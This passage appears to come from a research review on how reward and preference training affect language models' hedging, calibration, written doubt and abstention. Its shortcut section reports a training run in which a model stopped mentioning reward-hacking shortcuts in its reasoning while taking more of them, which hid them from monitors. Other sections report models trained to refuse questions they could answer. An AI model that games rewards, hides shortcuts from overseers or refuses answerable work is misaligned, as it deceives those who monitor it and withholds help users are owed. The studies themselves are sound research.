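Zhou and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained models. They compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: one trained only to predict text, one also trained to imitate example answers, and one with preference training as well. For Meta's LLaMA-2 models, they compared the base versions with the fully trained chat versions. When prompts asked the models to express confidence, the base models used more hedges than certainty markers, while the preference-trained models did the reverse. The GPT-3 model trained to imitate examples but without preference training still used more hedges, which suggests that preference training caused the shift.

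Trained models favoured certainty markers, which is a little surprising because neither the raters nor the OpenAssistant reward model preferred them to plain text. The prompts may explain this, since a model that must comment on its confidence can't give the plain answer that would score best, and a certainty marker scores better than a hedge. Without such a request, the nine chat models in the study used any marker in only about 5% of their answers. The lack of markers matters because users in the same study relied on plain answers about as readily as on answers with certainty markers.

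The comparison can't prove that the graders' preference caused the change. OpenAI and Meta trained these models with their own reward models, not the one Zhou and colleagues tested, and the stages may have differed in other ways. The smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and one of Anthropic's early Claude models also didn't follow the pattern, since they used more hedges than certainty markers.

A second line of evidence concerns calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated and that later training damaged that calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on four-option questions with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It sorted the probabilities each model gave to the options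 into ten bands, then measured the gap between the average probability in each band and the share of those options that were right.

The average calibration gap was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 22 points for the trained models in their normal chat format, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Calibration got worse in all six, by between 5 points (the larger Llama model) and 36 points (the smaller Gemma model). Most of the increase came from the training rather than the format, since the trained models were 13 points worse than the base models when both received the question as plain text.

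The gap between confidence and accuracy also grew when the researchers asked models to state their confidence in words or numbers. With percentages, the average gap rose from 39 points in the base models to 61 in the trained ones. Each question had four options, three of them wrong, and the researchers asked about all four, so a model that gave every option 100% confidence would have had a gap of 75 points. Even the base models did badly on this test, which suggests that a model's probabilities and its stated confidence measure rather different things.

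All of these comparisons treat later training as a whole, which usually includes both imitation of example answers and preference training. Looking at what each kind of training rewards helps separate the two.

### Why reward training can remove doubt on its own

A base model learns by predicting text, and loses −ln(q) points when it gave probability q to the words that came next. Suppose it has read about many outages like the one in the example. The configuration was at fault in 70% of them, a disk in 20% and something else in 10%. If the model gives these causes probabilities a, b and c, its average loss is

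−0.7 ln(a) − 0.2 ln(b) − 0.1 ln(c).

The loss is lowest when a, b and c are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Predicting text therefore rewards a model for giving each cause a probability in proportion to how often it is right.

Now suppose that the model names one cause per report and a grader gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model names the configuration with probability q and the disk otherwise, its average score is

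0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.

The score keeps rising until q = 1, so a model that maximizes it will name the configuration every time, although its evidence is no better than before. Developers usually add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits the shift but doesn't reverse it. The model's probabilities still become too extreme, even though the grader in this example never sees a hedge.

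*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory that predicts good calibration in models trained to predict text, including the text of example answers, provided that the questions resemble the training data and the model can predict how its own answers would be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, although it doesn't rule it out. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames poor calibration on developers' priorities, because training improves what developers measure and they generally don't measure calibration.

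Sharper probabilities can also hide less likely explanations. If someone asked the base model for the cause of the outage a hundred times, about twenty answers would name the disk, while the trained model might never name it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work that calls a related effect "preference collapse", in which training on preferences leads a model to ignore other answers that could be right. Training may only stop the model from reporting these answers, though, without removing the knowledge behind them.

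### What happens when researchers change the reward

Leng and colleagues come closest to showing that a reward model's preference for confidence affects a model's output. They first compared two pairs of models from before and after preference training, asking each model to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards. The models in each pair shared the same starting point, so preference training is a likely cause, but the comparison alone doesn't show which feature of the training was responsible.

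They then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, using pairs of good and bad responses with made-up confidence ratings attached. Models trained with the corrected reward model were better calibrated than those trained with the original. The calibration gap for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school mathematics was 6.44 percentage points smaller than after ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

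The corrected training included prompts that asked for a confidence rating, and practice alone might have improved the ratings. Leng and colleagues therefore trained another model with the same prompts and the original reward model. It was less well calibrated than the model trained with the corrected reward model. Since the two runs differed in the reward model, this is good evidence that rewards cause at least part of the overconfidence. However, the result applies to numbers that a model gives on request, and a model could learn to give better numbers without expressing more uncertainty in its ordinary answers.

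The captioning experiment in *ClaimDiff-RL* provides the cleanest evidence on spontaneous hedges. Deducting reward for phrases like "possibly" roughly halved their use. The developers kept the rest of the reward the same, so the deduction almost certainly caused the difference. But a reward model that tends to score hedges lower without an explicit penalty gives a noisier signal, and its effect may be weaker.

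### A model that learned to hedge more

Preference training doesn't always reduce hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be". They also added stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three recent judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the altered answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. The judges also flagged one to three fewer of the 96 answers for describing things that weren't in the image.

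Because the researchers made both changes together, the extra points may have come from the stock opening, which could have made an answer sound more careful, rather than from the hedges. Judges rewarded the combined style, but this part of the study can't show how they would have treated the hedges alone.

The same team then looked at a large collection of image descriptions and answers that model judges had already rated. Preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones, and 1.85 times as many uses of "appears to be". The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these preferences with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Afterwards, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. It used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often, and "indicating", which the researchers also count as a hedge,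 3.7 times as often.

Longer answers could account for some of the increase, because they leave more room for hedges. But length alone should raise all the phrases by roughly the same factor, and some rose much more than others. Comparing one model before and after this training makes it fairly clear that the training caused the change. It is less clear that the judges' preference for hedges caused it. The rated responses came from twelve models, and if the better models also hedged more, judges who cared only about accuracy would have produced the same pattern. Training on labels from a grader that ignores style would help separate these explanations.

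A grader might have good reason to reward hedges in this setting, because the judges flagged more than half of the original answers as containing invented content. If an image shows no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller mistake than "there is a dog", and a lenient judge may deduct less for it. If the judge also deducts little for hedging a correct claim, hedging can raise the average score. *ClaimDiff-RL* expected captioning models to exploit this and added its deduction to stop them. Judges of short factual questions face a different choice, since a hedged answer either matches the reference or doesn't.

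Newer judges may also score hedges differently from older ones. EMBER's five judges are all at least two years older than the ones Liang and colleagues used, and no study here gives old and new judges the same answers. Anyone who wants to know how a particular grader treats hedges has to test it on the task in question.

### Do models simply follow the grader's taste?

The two image studies found opposite effects, which makes them more convincing together. The model hedged less than it otherwise would have in the study where the grader penalised hedges, and hedged more in the study where the preferences favoured them. Models shifting towards whatever scores well would explain both results, but a general tendency for training to make models sound confident would not.

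Models don't necessarily stop at the level of hedging the grader prefers. In the data that Liang and colleagues used, preferred responses had about one and a half times as many hedges as rejected ones, but the trained model used more than twice as many as it had before training. These ratios have different baselines, so they can't measure the overshoot exactly. Still, DPO learns only which of two responses is better, not how many hedges are enough. By the same reasoning, raters who slightly prefer unhedged text could produce a model that almost never hedges.

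The grader's taste is only one of several influences on a model's confidence. A right-or-wrong score can make a model's probabilities too extreme even if style isn't graded. The chat format also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as the user's. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

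This experiment changes only the apparent speaker, so it shows directly that the role affects stated confidence. A model may therefore give more than one estimate for the same answer. For example, a model that says it is 95% sure that the configuration caused the outage might say 75% if an engineer proposed the same diagnosis. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without any retraining, but three of the four proposed answers to each question were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have helped. The improvement in calibration doesn't show whether the lower numbers are better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which would matter most to an engineer choosing between two possible causes.

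## What happens when tentative language is penalized in written reasoning?

Many current models, known as reasoning models, write out their working before they answer. Doubt in that working can change what the model does next, while a hedge in the finished answer only informs the reader. A model that writes "wait, the disk logged errors too" may go back and check the disk. Penalizing words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" in the working could make the model worse at finding the answer and make it sound more certain.

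Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested this on mathematics problems. They measured expressed doubt by counting ten marker words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. To check the list, they collected 9,600 samples of written reasoning from eight models and had GPT-5 pick out every expression of doubt. The ten words and their variants covered 75% to 93% of occurrences of the most common expressions.

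One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, used an average of 182.5 markers per response on 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Its responses averaged 13,054 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it wrote a marker about every 70 tokens.

The markers serve different purposes. "Perhaps" and "might" are hedges. "Alternatively" often introduces another possibility, which may be a weak consideration, and "check" usually means the model is about to verify something. A penalty on all ten discourages hedging, looking for alternatives and checking, so we can't tell from its effect which of these matters most.

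### Penalizing ten words

Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO, using eight attempts at each problem and rewarding right answers. Ordinary GRPO applies a response's relative score, A, to every token in it. The researchers changed the value at each marker to

min(A, −0.5).

Suppose four of the eight attempts are right. Each token normally gets +1 in a right attempt and −1 in a wrong one. With the penalty, a "maybe" in a right attempt gets −0.5 while the words around it still get +1, and a "maybe" in a wrong attempt still gets −1. If all eight attempts are right, A is 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem under ordinary GRPO, but with the penalty each "maybe" still gets −0.5. Training therefore makes the markers less likely on every problem, whether or not the doubt was useful.

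When tentative language was penalized, the model's responses became shorter and less accurate. The model was still rewarded for right answers, so it had a strong incentive to find a way of working without tentative language, but apparently it couldn't do so completely. Because the researchers deliberately changed one part of the training, this is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in accuracy.

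It is slightly weaker evidence that the loss of doubt was responsible, because losing ten common words could disrupt a model's writing for other reasons. A run that penalized ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would help settle this.

In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) blocked nine of the ten words while two larger DeepSeek models were answering, without retraining them. Performance dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other words, so the experiment may understate how much they relied on expressing doubt. Models would probably make similar substitutions if an explanation grader deducted points for a fixed list of phrases.

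### Learning from solutions without doubt

Kim and colleagues set out to explain a problem with self-distillation, a method in which one copy of a model sees the solution and acts as a teacher, while another copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing it. A teacher that already has the answer has little to be unsure about. When they gave the DeepSeek model a full solution, its responses averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uncertainty markers. Shorter responses explain only part of the drop in markers, since the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell, from 14 to about 5.

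To test whether this confident style does harm, they trained one copy of the DeepSeek model on 800 correct solutions it had written with the answer in view, and another on 800 correct solutions it had written unaided. The table shows accuracy on four sets of test problems. The AIME and the AMC are American mathematics competitions for school students.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
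|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 800 unaided solutions | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| 800 solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

A grader that checked only final answers would have given both sets of training data full marks, but training on the confident solutions cut the model's AIME 2024 score by more than half. Besides expressing less doubt, those solutions were about six times shorter, and the model may have learned from them to jump to a conclusion as if it had already seen the answer.

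In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues avoid that problem by never showing the model a solution. They told each of five models to "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps", then trained each model on its own solutions to 800 problems it had solved under this instruction. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the reported percentages can be converted into numbers of problems solved.

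| Model | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

For the first three models, the difference is only two to four problems, which could easily be chance. But all five got worse, and the largest model's fall from 24 to 13 is hard to attribute to chance. However, the 800 problems were ones the model could solve without expressing doubt, so they were probably easier than average, and training on easy problems might do some damage by itself.

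Eight hundred solutions are too few to teach or erase much mathematics, so Kim and colleagues describe expressing doubt as a habit that models can quickly pick up or lose. In another test, they trained models on 800 solutions from stronger reasoning models, all full of markers of doubt. Accuracy rose by as much as 2.6 times in three models that hadn't been through reasoning training, but it fell in others of similar size. Before this training, the models that got worse had assigned very low probabilities to words like "wait" in those positions, which may be why they couldn't use the new style well.

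Putting tentative words back into confident solutions doesn't seem to help much either. In the self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues asked the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible in its reasoning. It wrote about 10 uncertainty markers per 1,000 tokens, much closer to the unaided rate of 14, but the model that learned from it still lost a lot of accuracy. The teacher already knew the answer, so most of its tentative words may not have reflected real uncertainty. If so, a grader that rewarded such words could get more of them without getting better reasoning.

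### How doubts that are usually wrong can help

A model can correct itself after running into an obvious contradiction, or it can doubt a step that shows no sign of being wrong. The companion paper found that, on average across four reasoning models, only 24.4% of the second kind of doubt arose when the work was actually wrong, as judged by GPT-5.

A grader that scored each doubt as a claim would discourage models from voicing doubts. With one point for a right claim and one off for a wrong one, a doubt that is right 24.4% of the time loses about half a point on average. But a false alarm in written reasoning may add only a few lines of checking, while a justified doubt can lead the model to correct its answer. If a false alarm does no harm beyond the added checking, voicing the doubt is worthwhile whenever catching an error is worth more than the effort of about four checks.

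To test whether expressing doubt can help a model correct a wrong answer, Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts by two of the Qwen models partway through, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. It then reached the right answer in around 15% of cases. When they cut attempts off 90% of the way through and added nothing, almost none recovered. The phrase gives no hint about where the mistake is, so the models must have been able to find some of their own errors but hadn't done so without the prompt. The researchers tested only failed attempts, however, and the same phrase might also lead a model to abandon some right answers, which would reduce the overall benefit.

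Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a model chooses each token from the text so far, so a doubt it never writes down can't influence what comes next. That is probably too strong, because a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can reuse internal results from earlier tokens when it computes later ones, so an unwritten doubt could have some effect. But it's plausible that writing the doubt down makes the model much more likely to act on it.

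They also give a mathematical argument. Let H₀ be the model's uncertainty about the answer at the start, and η a lower level that it needs to reach. Suppose that, until it gets there, it writes a doubt at each step with probability at least ρ, and each doubt reduces its uncertainty by at least δ. The expected number of steps is then at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ).

A penalty that halved ρ, the rate of written doubt, would double this limit. With H₀ = 3, η = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and one doubt every 70 steps, the limit would rise from 1,750 steps to 3,500. The proof is sound, but it assumes that every written doubt makes progress. A model that writes "wait" five times and repeats the same calculation each time isn't making progress, and there is evidence that some models do something like this.

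### When doubt wastes words

Kim and colleagues compared training records from an earlier project and found that self-distillation improved accuracy on chemistry questions faster than ordinary GRPO, even though the model wrote much less. The earlier project reported similar improvements in other sciences, tool use and programming, along with fewer markers.

The researchers think the difference comes from how varied the problems are. The 2,400 chemistry questions are of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. The programming problems were the same 131 in training and testing. The mathematics collection has 14,000 problems of many types, and the tests come from separate competitions. A model that has practiced one kind of calculation hundreds of times can usually solve it without stopping to reconsider. On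 an unfamiliar problem, its first idea is more likely to be wrong, so reconsidering helps more.

The researchers tested this by training on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to hurt the training score compared with GRPO. On competition problems outside the training set, self-distillation did worst after training on the fewest problems. This is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison with chemistry, because the subject and the model stay the same.

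A developer could also easily miss the damage, because a model trained to sound sure may score well on the kinds of outage in its training data and badly on a new kind. Engineers are most likely to need the less obvious possible causes when the outage is new.

Models can also express too much doubt. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes long reasoning before answering. When Kim and colleagues trained it in this mode with ordinary GRPO, it used fewer markers of doubt and its competition results stayed about the same. With the mode off, its responses were short at first, and GRPO increased both its use of markers and its accuracy. GRPO scored only the final answer in both cases, so training could reduce or increase expressed doubt, depending on which helped the model answer correctly.

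In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) found a case where more expressions of doubt accompanied lower accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-4B with a form of self-distillation, its use of the ten markers rose by 70.9%, and its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems fell from 46.8% to 42.4%. When they added a training signal that guides which earlier parts of the text the model uses at each step, marker use rose by only 4.4%, and accuracy reached 50.8%.

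Wrong answers contained more markers of doubt than right ones. After ordinary self-distillation, wrong answers had 20.3 markers per 1,000 tokens and right ones had 16.4. With the added signal, the figures were 13.7 and 12.1. A developer therefore can't assume that reasoning with more markers is better. But doubt doesn't necessarily cause errors, since hard problems tend to produce both more doubt and more mistakes.

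The fall in accuracy is a bigger problem for Kim and colleagues' argument, although response length may explain some of it. During training, the model without the added signal went from writing responses of 1,100 tokens to writing responses of 6,100. When Arib and colleagues raised the limit on test responses from 16,000 to 38,000 tokens, the gap between the two versions shrank from 8.4 points to 5.8. The model that expressed more doubt had apparently been reaching the lower limit on some problems.

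Self-distillation removed doubt in one project but added it in the other, probably because Arib and colleagues used a teacher in thinking mode and a student with that mode switched off. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B writes far more markers of doubt in thinking mode, so a student could pick up the habit from such a teacher. Accuracy fell in both projects, which suggests that the amount of doubt matters less than whether it leads to useful work. The more accurate of Arib and colleagues' two trained models wrote "wait" about half as often as the other but "check" more than twice as often.

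### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model may openly discuss a shortcut in its written reasoning before taking it, and a developer would want to know about that.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini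 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

If the signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the reasoning by searching for those words would have seen a large drop and might have concluded that the model was behaving better.

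In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the silence. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models may discover more shortcuts as training continues anyway. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

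Penalizing markers of doubt and penalizing mentions of shortcuts had different effects, probably because the penalized words did different things for the model. Expressing doubt helped it solve mathematics problems, so it got fewer right when doubt was penalized. Mentioning a shortcut didn't help it take the shortcut, so it could avoid the penalty by leaving out the mention and still get the reward. The model kept taking shortcuts, and they became harder to detect.

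Accuracy scores would therefore reveal the first problem, at least on unfamiliar tasks, but not the second. A model that hides its shortcuts may even appear to improve, since the shortcuts raise its score.

Penalizing a weak consideration can affect the model's own work or only what its reader learns, depending on which part of the text the grader reads. While a model is working out why servers failed, the possibility of a bad disk may lead it to request the disk's health record. Once it has finished and is writing the report, mentioning the disk helps only the engineer. Penalizing speculation only in the report doesn't make the diagnosis any harder, but penalizing it in the reasoning too may stop the model from ever requesting the record.

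### Does the model still have the doubts?

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that a model that stops expressing doubt can also become more certain. They measured entropy, which is low when a model assigns most of the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability across several. After self-distillation, the DeepSeek model's average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, and they conclude that its internal uncertainty had decreased.

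The markers can't account for much of that fall. Entropy was unusually high where the model wrote them, averaging 1.34, but they made up only about 1.4% of its tokens, so removing them would lower the overall average by about 0.014. Average entropy hardly changed in the second model in the comparison, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, going from 0.100 to 0.099. Low entropy also doesn't show that a model is confident in its answer. A model could write "the cause was a bad configuration" with little uncertainty about each word and still, if asked, give the disk a 20% chance of being the cause.

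None of these experiments penalized speculation in a final explanation and then tested what the model still considered. The image-captioning experiment that deducted points for phrases like "possibly" penalized the finished text, and the captions omitted slightly more facts, but counting omissions can't show whether the model had noticed those facts. Yue and Vance recovered answers that their model had learned to withhold, but their grader had rejected short factual answers, not speculation.

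Google's comparison run suggests a way to test this. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same outages and deduct points for speculation in both. The grader would read only the final report for one copy, and both the report and the reasoning for the other. A third copy would train without the deduction. They could then check whether each copy still considers the disk, both before and after asking it about other causes.

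If the results from mathematics and from Google's run carry over, the first copy should leave the disk out of its report but keep investigating it. The second should investigate it less often and do worse on unfamiliar outages. But because the same model writes both the reasoning and the report, the first copy's habit of leaving out unlikely causes could spread from its report to its reasoning, even if the grader never reads the reasoning. Yue and Vance found a similar effect, in which rewarding longer answers to some questions also made answers to other questions longer.

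## Does right-or-wrong scoring teach models to guess?

Besides leaving out a single suspicion, a model can withhold its whole answer. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should do this, and researchers now call the choice to withhold an answer the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a formulation, which it traces to Chow's paper, that penalizes both errors and refusals. The system should refuse whenever the expected penalty for an error is higher than the penalty for refusing.

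Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than refusing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from well-known leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Its model judge uses a ten-point scale, on which a refusal might get 3 or 4 for failing to help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

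They propose a score of 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, 0 and −L, where

L = t / (1 − t).

Half credit for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each error. Credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3, and credit of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. This is the inclusion threshold applied to a whole answer.

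Accuracy alone can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and scored 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. This shows that GPT-5-mini's earlier accuracy was lower because it declined more questions, rather than because it had less knowledge.

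Models start guessing before they take these tests, when they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that a well-calibrated model trained only to predict text will invent facts at a rate roughly equal to the share of facts that appear just once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. So right-or-wrong scoring might only preserve guessing that began earlier. It would take training experiments to show that the scoring teaches models to guess.

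### Stating the score in the question

Kalai and colleagues first tested how scoring affects a developer's choices. They gave four leading models a simple safeguard against invented answers. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table shows the results when the questions included no information about scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without an error penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point.

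| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed 19 of Gemini's wrong answers and 10 of its right ones. Plain accuracy counts only right answers, so the check lowers it by 10 points, and a developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard would drop the check. If each wrong answer also subtracted 1 point, the check would raise the score by 19 − 10 = 9 points.

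The researchers then had each question state the credit for abstaining, which was 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. They call this an open rubric. The check now improved every model's score at every credit level. With credit of 0.5, for example, GPT-5's score on the equivalent penalty scale rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With no credit, its accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

That last gain came from a different procedure. The instructions at that level told the model never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding both. The original check also raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a penalty of 1 that the questions didn't mention, so the penalty didn't have to be stated for caution to help. Stating it lets a model guess on one test and abstain on another, so developers can compare models without punishing the cautious ones.

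The four models only partly used the information. They abstained more as the credit rose, but without the check they all still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

### Training with credit for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) test most directly whether the scoring itself teaches guessing. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A refusal scored 0 in the main version and −1 in another version, as in right-or-wrong scoring. They also tried scoring refusals at −0.5 and +0.5.

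If a refusal scores a, answering has a higher expected score than refusing when 2p − 1 is greater than a, which means the probability p of a correct answer must be above (1 + a) / 2. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which could use retrieved documents.

| Training | Break-even | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Refusal scores −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
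| Refusal scores −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Refusal scores 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Refusal scores +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Right-or-wrong scoring almost eliminated refusals, and each increase in the score for refusing brought more of them back. Because the researchers changed only that score, this is strong evidence that right-or-wrong scoring teaches a model to guess. Training without scoring can also teach guessing. When the researchers trained the same model only to imitate examples, all of which contained a correct answer, it also stopped refusing and got 49.3% of the questions wrong.

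The table also shows roughly how many right answers were lost to refusals. Raising the score for refusing from −1 to 0 produced 23.8 more refusals per 100 questions, with 20.1 fewer wrong answers and 3.7 fewer right ones, so about one additional refusal in six replaced a right answer. Raising it again to +0.5 produced 9.7 more refusals, and about 63% of those replaced right answers.

Whether those last refusals were needless depends on how heavily an error is penalized. An answer that is 63% likely to be right earns 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 on average, and refusing earned 0.5, so the model was right to refuse under the rule it trained on. A developer who dislikes the result should change the rule. The tradeoff also varies with the questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the model trained on right-or-wrong scoring answered 26.1% correctly and 73.7% incorrectly, while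 the model that got 0 for refusing answered 15.0% correctly and 15.9% incorrectly.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) objects that the TruthRL reward fixes the break-even point at 50% however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for refusing that rises to 1 on questions the model always gets wrong and falls to −1 on questions it always gets right. On questions the model gets right half the time, refusing still earns 0 and an attempt averages 0, so the break-even point stays at 50%. The proposed reward instead changes how strongly training pushes the model to refuse hard questions and answer easy ones.

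### Refusing questions it can answer

A model can also refuse when answering would score higher under its own scoring rule. The worst case in the TruthRL experiments came from an older method called R-Tuning. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each CRAG question, and if none was right, they trained the model to reply "I don't know". Before this training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems in a test of grade-school mathematics. Afterwards, it declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. A model trained with the TruthRL reward declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Refusing had spread to an unrelated subject under R-Tuning, much as it spread between former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's experiment.

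Penalizing errors can cause the same problem within a single subject. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with a penalty high enough that answering everything would lose points on average. They tracked 500 held-out questions of the kind the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

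In a control run that removed the reward signal only from hard questions, the model kept answering easy ones. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones in the original run. The quickest way for a model to stop losing points on hard questions is to become less willing to answer anything, and it may do this before it learns to tell hard questions from easy ones.

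The mathematics shows why the model then gets stuck. Let a be its probability of answering a question, v the log-odds of answering, and v₀ the log-odds before training. In the simplest version of the model, the push on v is

a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)p − L − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket is the average score for answering. The second is the usual term that keeps a model close to its starting point, with strength β. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but about 0.001 when a is 0.001. A model that almost always refuses is therefore barely pushed back towards answering, even on questions where an answer would earn points. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

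A larger Qwen model in the same study collapsed just as quickly and kept refusing for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again, although that was a single run. The design also made refusal unusually easy, because the first word of each response had to be one of two words meaning "answer" or "refuse". Che and colleagues didn't test refusals in free-form text.

They suggest that TruthRL avoided this collapse because it used a penalty of only 1 and its models probably gained points on average by answering. That fits Llama with retrieved documents, which was right slightly more often than wrong before training. It fits less well with the Qwen model that Wei and colleagues trained without documents, which started out right on 30.6% of the CRAG test questions and wrong on 48.1%. After training, the Qwen model still answered about a third of the questions and got about three-quarters of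 those right. Perhaps free-form refusals are less prone to collapse, or the training questions were easier than the test questions.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) offer a simple rule for when a model stops attempting answers. If "I don't know" earns a reward of b, and an attempt earns r with probability p, attempting is the better choice as long as pr is greater than b. They tested this rule on seven combinations of model and task, including one in which a model could decline grade-school math problems. No run that started with pr above b collapsed.

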